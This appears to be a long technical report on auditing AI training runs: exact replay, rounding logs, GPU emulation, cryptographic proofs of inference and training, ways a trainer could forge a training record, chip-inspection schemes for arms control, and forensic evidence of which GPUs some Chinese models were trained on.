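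If volunteers choose steps at random, many will repeat each other's work. After as many replays as there are steps, about 37% of the steps would still be unchecked. After five times as many, about 545 steps would remain. For n steps, the expected number of replays needed to cover them all is

n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ≈ n × (ln n + 0.577)

For 80,957 steps, that is about 960,000 replays, or nearly 12 per step. They would take about 250,000 hours on an H100, roughly eight times the GPU time of the original run.

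Even this assumes that each volunteer can download the state right before the chosen step. But the released checkpoints are 100 steps apart, so a volunteer first has to run an average of 49.5 earlier steps. Checking one random step would take an H100 about 13 hours. Replaying a whole segment of 100 steps and comparing the hash at each one makes more sense, and would take about 25 hours for most segments. If volunteers chose segments at random, covering all 810 would take about 5,900 replays.

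A public list of unclaimed segments would reduce that to 810. The total would be about 21,000 H100-hours plus hashing time, which is less than the original run used. A few hundred people with good GPUs could do this in a few weeks, but hobbyists with laptops probably couldn't.

The volunteers also have to be honest. Others can check a reported mismatch by replaying the same step, but a volunteer who reports a match may not have run anything, and the trainer could create many fake volunteers. Each segment therefore needs several checks by people who are unlikely to be working together, or by people the reader already trusts. Choosing segments at random helps because some get checked more than once, although the repeat checks are spread unevenly.

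Donaghy and colleagues report no completed audits of OPEN-1B by outsiders, who had had little time to try because the paper accompanied the model's release. The model can be audited, but it should not be described as audited until there are independent replays.

Gensyn also has a commercial interest in the method. A later note on its *Litepaper* (2022) says the company is building a custom network on the Ethereum blockchain and a reproducible runtime for machine learning. Gensyn also offers a tool that produces a receipt for each run, which others can use to check the result. Eight of the 2025 RepOps paper's nine authors listed Gensyn as an affiliation. That is a reason to want tests by people who don't sell the technology, though it doesn't make the paper's measurements wrong, and the 12.2-fold slowdown it reports is unflattering to the method.

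Donaghy and colleagues have released the training code and the audit software, but they call RepOps "proprietary". If auditors can't inspect the library's source code, they have to trust it, since every replay would repeat any flaw in it. Matching bits from an independently written library would be much stronger evidence. To write one, somebody would need an exact specification of every rounding and every order of addition in RepOps.

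## Can a run trained with ordinary fast arithmetic be checked exactly?

A run trained with ordinary fast arithmetic can in principle be checked exactly, if the training record specifies everything that affects the rounding. So far, researchers have done this only for small training runs, and the larger demonstrations are of inference. The trainer can log how its chips rounded, or record its hardware and software precisely enough for a verifier to imitate them. With a cryptographic proof, the verifier would not have to rerun the training, but such a proof requires a different kind of arithmetic.

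### Logging the rounding decisions

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to remove most disagreements between two chips' results. The trainer computes each layer in fp64, a 64-bit format, and rounds the outputs to fp32 before the next layer uses them. The chips usually disagree only in the last digits of a result, so their fp64 results usually round to the same fp32 value.

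The exceptions are results that fall on either side of a midpoint. The fp32 values 1 and 1.00000012 are neighbours, and the midpoint between them is about 1.00000005960464. Suppose the trainer's chip returns 1.0000000596047 and the verifier's returns 1.0000000596046. The trainer rounds up to 1.00000012 and the verifier rounds down to 1, which makes the difference between their results about a million times larger.

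The trainer therefore logs "up", "down" or "ignore" for every output. Here it logs "up". The verifier rounded down, so it moves to the next fp32 value above, 1.00000012, which matches the trainer's value.

"Ignore" is for results that lie very close to an fp32 value. If the trainer gets 1.0000001192092 and the verifier gets 1.0000001192093, both round to 1.00000012, but the trainer rounds up and the verifier rounds down. A verifier who copied "up" would end at 1.00000024, which is wrong. So the trainer logs a direction only if rounding moved the value by more than a threshold τ. If the chips never disagree by more than d, and neighbouring fp32 values are ε apart, the method works when

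d < τ < ε/2 − d

The first inequality prevents false corrections, and the second ensures that the trainer logs a direction whenever the chips might round differently. A suitable τ exists only if d is less than a quarter of the gap.

Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image network with 23 million weights, on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned GPT-2 (117 million weights by their count) on Shakespeare. They used three types of NVIDIA GPU (A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti), and every pairing of trainer and verifier produced identical weights. When they rounded to fp32 without a log, the weights still drifted apart. They also had to change how the program drew random numbers, because for lists of more than 40,960 entries, PyTorch's generator did not give the same numbers on all the GPUs they tried.

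### How large are the logs?

The verifier uses very few of the log's entries. In each training step it corrected about 25 of 456 million values for ResNet-50 and about 21 of 92 million for GPT-2. But the trainer doesn't know in advance which values the verifier's chip will round differently, so it has to log them all. Each entry has three possible values, so five entries fit into one byte (3⁵ = 243). After further compression, the logs took 96 MB per step for ResNet-50 and 20 MB for GPT-2. At that rate, training ResNet-50 for 100 passes through CIFAR-10 produces about 7.5 TB of logs, while the network's weights take 92 MB.

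For GPT-2, Srivastava and colleagues report that their logs are 140 times smaller than the 2.78 GB needed to save the weights at every step. But 117 million fp32 weights take only about 470 MB, so a ratio of about 25 seems fairer.

Even that advantage disappears with large batches, because the log grows with the number of layer outputs, which grows with the number of tokens. Each GPT-2 step covered only 512 tokens, so the log took about 39 kB per token. At the same rate, an OPEN-1B step of 4.7 million tokens would produce about 180 GB, more than ten times the size of a complete checkpoint. The true figure would probably be higher, since OPEN-1B is a larger model with more outputs per token.

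A trainer could avoid most of this storage by producing logs only for the segments that the verifier selects. It would log each segment while rerunning it on the same type of GPU as before, which gives the original bits if the software is deterministic. The published hashes of the weights would show whether the rerun matched the original.

The measured time overhead was modest. Each training step took 17% longer for the trainer and 29% longer for the verifier on ResNet-50, and 38% and 69% longer on GPT-2. These figures cover only the time added by rounding and disk writes. They exclude the slowness of higher-precision arithmetic, which Srivastava and colleagues list as a separate limitation. An H100's peak speed in fp64 is about a fifteenth of its peak speed in bf16, so a developer who trains in bf16 would not consider fp64 ordinary fast arithmetic.

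The condition d < ε/4 fails more often if fp32 is the higher precision and bf16 the lower one, a natural pairing because GPUs already add bf16 products in fp32. If the terms of a sum are near 1, two chips might disagree by about 10⁻⁷. If those terms nearly cancel, leaving a total near 10⁻⁵, neighbouring bf16 values are only 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. The two results may then be more than one bf16 value apart, which a log of "up" and "down" can't correct. With fp64 and fp32, the terms would have to cancel far more completely before this happened. The experiments don't show how often it would happen in a bf16 language model.

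Srivastava and colleagues leave training on many GPUs to future work. The larger demonstrations since then, OPEN-1B and CertiSum, use reproducible arithmetic instead of logs (see "How is training made to give the same bits, and at what cost?"), so they don't show that logging scales.

### Can the trainer abuse the log?

A rounding log gives the trainer some influence over the verifier's calculation. When the verifier's value lies near a midpoint, the trainer can choose which way it is rounded, so n such values allow up to 2ⁿ different models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this is too little freedom to plant a chosen behaviour, since every candidate still comes from the agreed data and settings. They found that changing the order of the data moved the final weights about 120 times as far as changing the GPU did. This is some reassurance, but the distance the weights move is a poor guide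 to what a deliberately chosen change can do. They leave the question open.

Their argument also assumes that the trainer fills in the log honestly. In the published algorithm, if the verifier's value rounded down but the log entry is "up", the verifier rounds up without checking that the value was near a midpoint. A dishonest trainer could therefore shift a large share of the layer outputs by one fp32 ULP. To prevent this, the verifier can reject any correction to a value that lies farther from the midpoint than the largest difference between chips in honest runs. It can also count the corrections, since a step with a million of them instead of 25 is obviously suspect.

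### Recording the configuration

Cankaya keeps the arithmetic unchanged and records the conditions that determine it. For inference on NVIDIA GPUs without atomic additions, the GPU product, the software (including any custom kernels), the number format, the division of work among GPUs and the batch size all had to stay the same for repeated runs to match. The record must also include the exact weights.

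The provider records the division of work separately for reading the prompt and for generating the answer. It also records the batch size of every forward pass as one integer. If the software mixes prompts and answers in one pass, the provider must also record the length and status of each sequence.

The provider can also store a hash of one vector from deep inside the network, such as the last layer's output for the last token. That vector depends on nearly everything computed before it, so the provider doesn't have to keep the rest.

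A verifier with the right GPU can repeat the calculation. The GPU doesn't always have to be the same product as the one used for training. In Cankaya's tests, an H100 and an H200 gave identical results, but an A40 and an A100 did not, although NVIDIA classes both as Ampere chips.

Replaying a run on a different GPU model from the original misses some changes that an exact match would catch. Cankaya compared results across the A100 and H100 and found that switching attention kernels caused differences five to ten times larger than the ordinary gap between the two chips. Changing the batch size caused differences about as large as that gap, so the verifier couldn't detect it. A developer could therefore hide extra inputs by processing them in the same batch.

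### Imitating a GPU on an ordinary processor

Cankaya also wrote an emulator, a program that runs on an ordinary processor and calculates the bits a given GPU would return. It has to reproduce every rounding step, including those in the GPU's hardware.

For tensor cores, the emulator repeats the circuit's steps with integers, including the 26-bit window on the A100 that cuts off small digits. Suppose the running total on an A100 is 1 and the next block contains eight products, each equal to 2⁻²⁵. Each product lies just below the window, so the circuit discards all eight and the total stays at 1. If the emulator instead added that block first, starting from 0, it would keep the sum of 2⁻²², and adding 1 later would give about 1.00000024. The emulator therefore has to process the blocks in the GPU's order as well as copy the arithmetic within each block.

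For approximate functions such as exponentials, Cankaya fed every possible 32-bit input to the GPU once and stored the results in a table, which takes 4 GB for exponentials. The emulator then looks up the answer and needs no GPU. It also rounds to bf16 wherever the GPU writes intermediate results to memory, and it rounds once instead of twice wherever the compiler fused a multiplication with an addition.

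The main test used Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. Each of its 36 layers has an attention block and a feed-forward block, which processes every token separately. Cankaya compared the emulator with two NVIDIA libraries, the open-source CUTLASS and the closed cuBLAS, which PyTorch normally uses:

| GPU | Blocks tested | Compared with CUTLASS | Compared with cuBLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
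| A100 | Feed-forward and attention | Identical | Identical |
| L40S | Feed-forward | Identical | Identical |
| H100 | Feed-forward | Identical | Identical at 250, 1,000 and 4,000 tokens, but 37.9% of one multiplication's outputs differ at 100 tokens |
| L40 | Feed-forward | Identical | 42.1% of outputs differ at 256 tokens and 16.7% at 8,000 |

The attention test covered about 71 million intermediate values. On the A100, the emulator also reproduced a full forward pass through all 36 layers. The mismatches with cuBLAS come from its choice of kernels, some of which are proprietary. The emulator covers only ordinary dense models. Cankaya inspected the code of a mixture-of-experts model and expects it to involve no new kinds of arithmetic, but did not test it.

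### How fast is it?

Cankaya estimates how many processors the emulator would need but gives no measured speed for it. Checking 3,200 sequences of 6,000 tokens a day, for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, would take about three large server processors at ordinary speed. Emulation probably multiplies this by at least ten. Cankaya concludes that tens to hundreds of processors are enough, but the most demanding case in the estimate, with ten times as many sequences, each 100,000 tokens long, needs 275 processors at ordinary speed and about 2,750 with a tenfold slowdown.

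The estimate gives a 96% chance of catching a provider that misreports 0.1% of its sequences. This assumes the 3,200 sequences are independent draws, but they come from only 50 batches. If the provider misreports whole batches, the chance of catching it with 50 draws is only about 5%.

By the same method, one training step of OPEN-1B would take about eight hours on one of these processors, assuming that a training step takes three times as much arithmetic as a forward pass. A model with 100 billion active weights and the same batch would need about 20 processor-days per step. A verifier could realistically run a few such steps, but not hundreds of long segments.

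### What would training add?

Nobody has yet shown that the emulator works for training, and several parts are missing. The backward pass multiplies matrices of other shapes and layouts, so it uses kernels that Cankaya did not catalogue. The trainer would have to replace any kernel that adds gradients atomically. The trainer would also have to record the order in which the GPUs combine their gradients, and the emulator would have to follow it. The emulator would also have to reproduce the optimizer's arithmetic and any random numbers that training uses for rounding.

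None of this looks impossible, and developers such as DeepSeek already train with deterministic kernels for their own reasons. But an emulator has to get all of these details right. A single wrong assumption about the order of a sum would produce a mismatch in an honest run, and the verifier would have to work out whether the emulator or the developer was at fault.

### Recovering a hidden order of addition

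cuBLAS is the most awkward gap in such an emulator because NVIDIA does not disclose the order in which its kernels add numbers. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (September 2026) shows how to find this order without seeing inside the kernels, using three carefully chosen numbers.

Two of them are 1,024 and −1,024, and the third is 2⁻¹⁵. The third is less than half an fp32 ULP at 1,024, so adding it to 1,024 changes nothing. If the small number is added to 1,024 before −1,024 is, the total is 0. If the two large numbers cancel first, the total is 2⁻¹⁵. We can therefore tell from the total whether the two large numbers were added together first.

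In one example, the library has to add 576 products. The small number is at position 0, the large pair is at positions m and m + 1, and every other product is zero. The researchers ran the multiplication for one value of m after another:

- For m from 1 to 191 the total was 0, so the library added 1,024 to the partial sum that held the small number.
- From m = 192 the total was 2⁻¹⁵, so the pair had moved into a separate partial sum and cancelled there.
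- At m = 383 alone the total went back to 0, because the pair straddled another boundary. Its two halves reached the final addition separately, and 1,024 absorbed the small number before −1,024 arrived.

The kernel therefore splits the sum into three parts of 192 products each and adds the three results at the end.

Nobody could repeat this for every possible matrix, but cuBLAS chooses from a finite list of methods. The researchers built a table of these methods for each GPU generation and library version, and wrote their own kernels that add in the same orders. On the GB300, a recent NVIDIA GPU, they compared 110,813 randomly chosen matrix shapes in 16-bit arithmetic, with ten sets of inputs for each. The results were identical for all but 60 shapes. On the older GB200 and H100, about 99.8% of the comparisons matched.

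The exceptions come from a bug in cuBLAS. For some very long sums, the library omits the last few terms. Multiplying two matrices of ones, with 8,648 products per sum, should give 8,648 in every entry, but cuBLAS gives 8,640. A verifier's exact replay has to reproduce the library's errors, because a correct calculation would not match the record.

These tables could help an emulator like Cankaya's because they fully specify the order of addition. The emulator can query cuBLAS for the kernel it would use for each matrix shape, but the result doesn't fully specify that order. The new kernels run at 56 to 93% of the speed of cuBLAS on large multiplications. But the researchers did not test a training job or measure whether a kernel that copies one GPU's order gives the same bits on another GPU. They treat attention only in theory.

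### Why cryptographic proofs need exact arithmetic

A cryptographic proof can show that a computation is correct without the verifier repeating it. A simple relative of these proofs, due to the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, checks a matrix multiplication. Suppose somebody claims that the product of

A = (1 2; 3 4) and B = (5 6; 7 8) is C = (19 22; 43 50)

where a semicolon separates the rows. The verifier picks a random vector, say x = (1, 10), and calculates B·x = (65, 87), then A·(B·x) = (239, 543). It also calculates C·x, which is (239, 543) as well. If the 22 in C were 23, C·x would begin with 249 and the check would fail. For two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the multiplication takes about 69 billion multiply-adds and the check only about 50 million.

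The check requires the two sides to be exactly equal. In floating-point arithmetic they would usually differ slightly even if C was computed honestly, so the verifier would again need a tolerance. Full proof systems extend the idea to whole programs by turning every operation into equations between whole numbers, usually remainders after division by a fixed prime. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) likewise rules out floating-point shortcuts on the GPU for a related kind of cryptographic computation, because the hardware has to compute exactly what the proofs describe.

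Rounding is possible in such a system, but it costs extra equations. To divide 1,000 by 256 and round down, the prover supplies a quotient q and a remainder r with

1,000 = 256·q + r and 0 ≤ r < 256

Only q = 3 and r = 232 satisfy both conditions. Without the second condition, a cheating prover could use q = 2 and r = 488. Floating-point addition takes far more equations to express, because they must also cover comparing exponents, shifting digits and handling ties. Whole-number arithmetic avoids most of this work, and the order of additions doesn't affect the result.

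### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which Anthropic developed with researchers from universities and the proof company StarkWare. A model provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. It can then attach a proof to each answer showing that this model produced it, without revealing the weights.

The test model was Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 16 billion of its roughly 400 billion weights for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that one H100 proves about 110 tokens per second. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 MB, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 to 21 seconds. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model in vLLM, and about 94 times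 as much at the heaviest load.

That takes a lot of computation, but it is much faster than before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. FlashProve takes about nine seconds.

However, the proof covers an integer version of the model, which picks its answer deterministically and reads at most 1,024 tokens. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, notes that none of 192 answers from ordinary floating-point inference matched the integer model's top choice at every token. A provider that wants exact proofs therefore has to serve the integer version. FlashProve doesn't show that anyone can prove what a fast floating-point program computed.

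A trainer that keeps its weights secret also needs a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing except that the claim is true. *Sable* (2026), another new system for proving inference, is not zero-knowledge. Its proofs would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 uses, so it suits models whose weights are already public.

### How far have proofs of training got?

Proofs of training are far behind. The largest clear example appears to be a 2024 system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, leaving aside fine-tuning methods that train only small added matrices. Srivastava and colleagues report that this system took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for a simplified image network with 10 million weights. At that speed, one pass through CIFAR-10 would take about 48 days. The rounding-log method trained and checked a comparable step in 6 seconds.

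In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the trainer commits to the finished weights and proves what loss they reach on text that an auditor selects. The paper reports results for models with up to 13 billion weights. Although its title includes "proof of training", the method doesn't prove how a model was trained, because the researchers think proving the whole training process would take too much computation to be practical for such models. As earlier sections explained, many different runs can reach the same loss, so this proof cannot confirm a training record.

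Training is harder to prove than inference, partly because the weights change at every step. FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to commit to a model and then reuses the commitment for around 16 million requests. Repeating the commitment for each of the 80,957 steps in OPEN-1B's training run would take six years on one machine. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for commercial services, stores about 32 bytes of encoded data per weight, or 13 TB for a model the size of Maverick, and every training step would make that data out of date. A proof of training would also have to cover the backward pass and the optimizer.

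Proving only a random sample of steps could reduce the computation needed. If proving a training step took 72 times as much computation as running it, proving 300 randomly chosen steps of an 80,957-step run would add about 27% to the run's total. That might be acceptable for a treaty, but nobody has shown that FlashProve's overhead would be the same for training, and the trainer would have to use proof-friendly arithmetic for the whole run.

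### Which route suits which verifier?

| Route | What the trainer records | What the verifier needs | Largest demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding logs | The usual training record, plus about 20 to 96 MB of log per small step | A GPU of another type, the data and the weights | Fine-tuning a model with 117 million weights |
| Recorded configuration | GPU product, weights, software versions, division of work, batch sizes | The same kind of GPU, or ordinary processors and an emulator, plus the weights | Inference with 4 billion weights in the emulator |
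| Cryptographic proof | A commitment to the weights and a proof for each computation | An ordinary processor, without the weights | Inference with 400 billion weights, or one training step with 10 million |

For a verifier that can see the weights, recording the configuration is the most practical of these methods. It adds almost nothing to the trainer's work if the kernels are already deterministic, and the verifier can use the same type of GPU as the trainer for most replays. A verifier that doesn't trust the chip or the library could then recheck a few operations with an emulator. Rounding logs are more useful if the verifier can't get the trainer's hardware and the trainer can spare the compute for higher precision.

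Of the three routes, only proofs let a trainer convince a rival without handing over its weights. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tentatively favors repeating sampled computations in isolated, air-gapped facilities, and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative in case they mature. For training, that preference fits the evidence, because such a facility with the right GPUs can protect the weights today, while no proof yet exists for even one training step of a large language model.

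## What does a successful replay leave unproven?

A successful replay confirms that the recorded code and data lead from one recorded state to the next. If every step matches exactly, the whole record is consistent with the final weights. But the trainer wrote the record, and may have chosen the starting weights or the data to fit a model already trained another way, or left out other training runs.

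### Was the start genuine?

The crudest way to falsify the record is to list the finished model as the random starting point, which leaves nothing to replay. A test of randomness would catch this. Choi and colleagues describe a subtler version, in which the starting weights look random but were chosen to be close to the model the trainer wants. They consider statistical tests of the starting weights too loose to prevent it.

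A trainer can also invent data that move the weights to any values it chooses. For example, suppose a model has a single weight w, predicts w·x, and has the gradient (w·x − y)·x, where y is the right answer. The weight is 0.3, the learning rate is 0.1, and the trainer wants the weight to be 0.5. An example with x = 1 and y = 2.3 has a gradient of −2, so one step moves the weight to exactly 0.5, and every replay of that step will match. But the trainer had to know that the weight was 0.3 to choose this example, because the same example would have moved a weight of 0.7 to 0.86.

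Choi and colleagues therefore make the trainer fix all the data before it can know any of the weights. The trainer hashes every document and computes the random seed as

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

where H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the documents, ∘ joins strings together, and r is a 32-bit number that the trainer chooses. One public generator turns s into the starting weights and another turns it into the order of the data. The documents at the end of that order serve as held-out text, so the trainer can't pick an easy set.

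The commitment has to come before training, because a trainer who could register a seed afterwards would first find weights and data that suited each other. Under this rule, the starting weights aren't set until the data are final. If the trainer later edits one character of a document, the seed changes, which changes all the starting weights and the whole data order. The edit then no longer fits the run it was meant for.

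The number r lets a trainer repeat an experiment with a different seed, so the trainer can choose among about 4.3 billion starting points. This barely helps the trainer start near a target set of weights. With a billion weights drawn from a bell curve, the best of those starts is only about 0.01% closer to a target of similar size than a typical start.

A more practical abuse is to complete several training runs and publish only the preferred model. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues described earlier, models from 20 ordinary runs differed widely in how often their outputs included admissions of their own failures. A trainer could publish the model with the lowest rate of such admissions, along with a truthful record of its run, and every replay would match.

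Choi and colleagues don't claim a proof. They assume the hash function is perfectly random, which no real function is. Their argument also doesn't cover data that would steer the model towards a target from almost any weights, although nobody knows how to construct such data. If replay is only approximate, their statistical test can show which segment a document belongs to but not its exact place in it, so the trainer has to save at least two checkpoints per pass through the data.

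### A genuine start followed by another run

A trainer can start from an honest seed, train honestly for a while, and then switch to a checkpoint from another run whose data it never disclosed. Choi and colleagues call this gluing. Replaying the segment that contains the switch would expose it, but a verifier who replays a random sample of segments will probably miss that segment.

A simulation of the attack switched between two GPT-2 runs after the ninth checkpoint. The weights moved abnormally far at the join, and the model after the join showed no lasting memory of the data it had supposedly trained on in earlier segments.

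A trainer can hide the jump by inserting mixtures of the two checkpoints, with a growing share of the second, so that each move is small. In another simulation, carefully chosen mixtures kept the loss looking normal. The memorization test still exposed the mixtures using only 1% of the data, because nobody had trained them on the documents listed beside them. The trainer could briefly train each mixture on its listed documents, but Choi and colleagues expect this to move the weights far enough to attract attention.

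### Did the trainer disclose every run?

A trainer could hand over a perfect record of training a permitted model while training a forbidden one on other chips, and replaying the permitted run can't reveal this. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that the verifier start from the chips instead of the record.

A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a fragment of the weights, called a shard. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) interrupts the chip at random moments and copies the shard to the trainer's storage. The firmware also computes a hash of the shard and either keeps the hash on the chip or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. If the timing were predictable, the trainer could swap in innocent weights just before each copy.

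Later, an inspector selects chips at random and reads their hashes. For each hash, the trainer must supply the matching shard and a record of the training that produced it. The verifier replays segments to check the record, then checks whether the run obeyed the rules, which might limit total computation, certain kinds of data, or the share of reinforcement learning. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

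He calculates how many chips the inspectors need to examine. A run of about 10²⁵ operations would occupy 314 NVIDIA H100s for a year. For a trainer with 100,000 H100s, that is 0.31% of them. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of taking at least one in 30 days. A randomly chosen chip therefore holds evidence of the run with a probability of about 0.3%, and

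1 − (1 − 0.003)ˢ ≥ 0.9

requires s to be about 770. Inspecting some 770 chips over the year gives a 90% chance of finding the run. For a world with 10 million chips, each three times as powerful as an H100, Shavit estimates 232,000 inspections a year. At 1,000 inspections per person, that would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

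Exact reproducibility would greatly reduce the storage the scheme needs. A 90-day run on 10,000 chips would produce about 90,000 snapshots. If each shard takes 10 GB, the copies fill 900 TB, while the hashes fill less than 3 MB. A trainer whose run is bitwise reproducible could delete the copies and regenerate any shard from the nearest checkpoint, as long as the firmware takes its snapshots between training steps. If replay is only approximate, the regenerated shard would have a different hash, so the trainer has to keep every copy.

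The scheme also has large gaps. The firmware would need to know where in memory the weights are, and Shavit knows of no simple way for it to distinguish training from other heavy computation such as climate modelling. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and the guarantee would not cover them. Owners could tamper with the firmware, which is why the inspections are physical. Governments would also need a registry of who owns which chips, and many chips sold by 2023 lack the necessary security features.

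Even a complete set of records covers only what went into each run. If the trainer had a forbidden model write some of the training documents, the replay would still match.

### What would count as a proof?

Shavit defines a "proof of training transcript" to make the verifier's task precise. A transcript here is the training record. A protocol tells the trainer what to record and the verifier what to check. It should meet three conditions:

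- The verifier accepts a true record with probability greater than 1 − δ₁, where δ₁ is small.
- The check takes no longer than a time J.
- No method that runs in less than a time F can turn the true record into a substantially different one that passes with probability greater than 1 − δ₂.

"Substantially different" means the trainer added or removed at least a certain number of training examples, or changed the settings by more than a certain amount. A false record that hides a handful of documents does not meet this definition.

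If δ₂ is 0.01, the last condition rules out only forgeries that pass more than 99% of the time, so a forgery that passes half the time is still allowed. For a related problem, Choi and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires the verifier to reject any feasible forgery with probability at least 1 − δ₂, where δ₂ is far below one half.

The problem is harder than the one Jia and colleagues set out to solve, where a stranger tries to claim somebody else's model. Here the forger ran the real training and knows its true record. Shavit also assumes that the forger may be willing to use more computation on the forgery than on the original run.

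In 2023, Shavit described existing schemes as heuristic and left provably secure, efficient methods to future work. He listed hardware noise as one of the obstacles, but reproducible arithmetic and the rounding logs of Srivastava and colleagues have since eliminated it in small runs. It is still an open question whether a trainer can construct a false record for a deep network (see "What does an exact match add?").

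Until there is a proof, the verifier's one tactical advantage is that the trainer has to commit to a record before it knows which tests the verifier will run. Shavit suggests keeping some tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity. Secret tests could deter a trainer who fears getting caught, but they can't assure outsiders who don't know what the tests are.

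### Can the data be fixed in advance?

The seed rule requires the whole dataset before the first training step. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training examples during training, so Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply. This excludes a lot of computation from the check. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* points out that a large part of reinforcement learning is generating and scoring answers.

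The trainer therefore has to store each answer as the model generated it, along with its score, the random draws, the checkpoint that produced it, and whatever outside tools returned. The text itself takes little space. At four bytes per token, ten billion tokens fill 40 GB, about two and a half times the size of one OPEN-1B checkpoint.

With this material, the verifier can replay the weight update, but a match shows only that training on these answers produces this update. The trainer could have written some of the answers itself, or run each prompt a hundred times and kept the answers it liked.

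The verifier can test where an answer came from without generating it again. It feeds the stored text into the recorded checkpoint, which computes the probabilities for every position in one pass. Suppose at some position the first word has a probability of 0.5, the second 0.3 and the third 0.2, and the recorded draw is 0.62. The draw lies between 0.5 and 0.8, so the model must have produced the second word. If the stored answer has the third word there, somebody changed it.

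This works even if the verifier's arithmetic differs slightly from the trainer's. If the boundaries between words are off by at most 0.0001, only draws within 0.0001 of a boundary are ambiguous. An ambiguous draw doesn't affect the rest of the check, because the verifier continues from the stored text rather than from its own choice.

The trainer also must not be able to influence the draws, or it could try different seeds until the model gave the answer it wanted. One solution, similar to the seed rule, is to derive the draws from a hash of the current checkpoint and the prompt's number. This requires exact replay, because if the verifier tolerates small differences in the weights, the trainer can change the last bit of one weight to get a new hash, and so new draws, as often as it likes.

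Outside tools are harder to check. A web search may return different pages next month, a program may time out on a slower machine, and a human grader may give a different score the second time. The verifier has to accept the stored results or ask whoever runs the tool to sign them. A trainer who forges tool results can show the model almost any text during training.

Choi and colleagues extend the seed rule to data that arrive in large batches by having the trainer derive a new seed from each batch before training on it. The batches must be too large for the trainer to try every order. Ten examples have about 3.6 million orders, which a computer can run through quickly, while 1,000 examples have more than 10²⁵⁰⁰. A trainer could treat each round of generated answers as a batch and log its hash before the update. That would show that the answers existed before the update, but the verifier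 would still need the other checks to find out who wrote them.

### Who may see the data?

Replay requires the data, weights and code, which trainers usually want to keep secret. Shavit's solution is a trusted cluster, a group of chips that the trainer and the verifier both trust and that has no connection to the outside world. At first the trainer gives the verifier only hashes of the record. When the check is due, the trainer loads the real files into the cluster. The two sides confirm that the files match the hashes, replay the selected segments there and take away only the result. They can also run other agreed programs, for example to search the training text for code that exploits security flaws, or to test the final model's abilities.

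Shavit expects clusters compatible with the trainer's hardware to be difficult to maintain. If a run is reproducible only on one type of GPU, an exact check requires that type. The two sides can check a run that is bitwise reproducible across hardware on any supported chips they both trust, including older ones.

Hashes can leak information too. If the trainer discloses a separate hash for every document, anyone with an identical copy of a book file can hash it and check whether the result is on the list. To prevent this, the trainer can add secret random bytes to each document before hashing it, and reveal those bytes only inside the cluster. Choi and colleagues suggest computing the seed with a Merkle tree, so that the trainer can show the verifier selected documents without disclosing the rest.

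Because of secrecy, the verifier gets answers only from the agreed programs, so it may miss a kind of forbidden data that nobody thought to search for.

The system's overhead also has to be low enough for trainers to accept. Shavit argues that they would comply far more readily with a 1% overhead than a 20% one, and that very strict verification can make countries less likely to comply with an arms-control agreement. By that standard, CertiSum's overhead of 12 to 60% is high, while the 2% reported for deterministic training with Megatron Core looks acceptable. A government that wants exact checks soon would therefore do better to build trusted clusters from the same types of GPU that trainers use than to require bit-identical results on every chip.

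Companies could start without a treaty. Shavit suggests they publish hashes of their training records and help one another verify them. He notes that this wouldn't prove that they had disclosed every model they trained.

### What can the weights show without a record?

Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (2026) examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's platform and found that developers often didn't say which chips they used for training. The weights themselves can sometimes reveal how a run began.

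On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the research group Unemployment Labs, published an analysis of six models from four Chinese developers. He concluded that the starting weights of all six are consistent with the use of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, which need a US licence for export to China.

His method uses weights that training never changed, such as those for symbols that don't occur in the training data. PyTorch divides the work of generating starting values among a GPU's threads, and the number of threads depends on how many processing units the chip has. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, NVIDIA's older Hopper chips have 132 processing units, while the two Blackwell groups have 148 and 152.

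Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives a simplified example from DePue in which 48 workers share the job and one of them puts three numbers at positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 workers, the same numbers go to positions 1, 41 and 81. Anyone who finds a seed and a layout that reproduce the surviving values therefore also learns how many processing units the chip had.

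DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout, then tested the best ones on weights he had held back. He estimated the strongest accidental match would be about 8 standard deviations above chance. The best matches for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations above chance.

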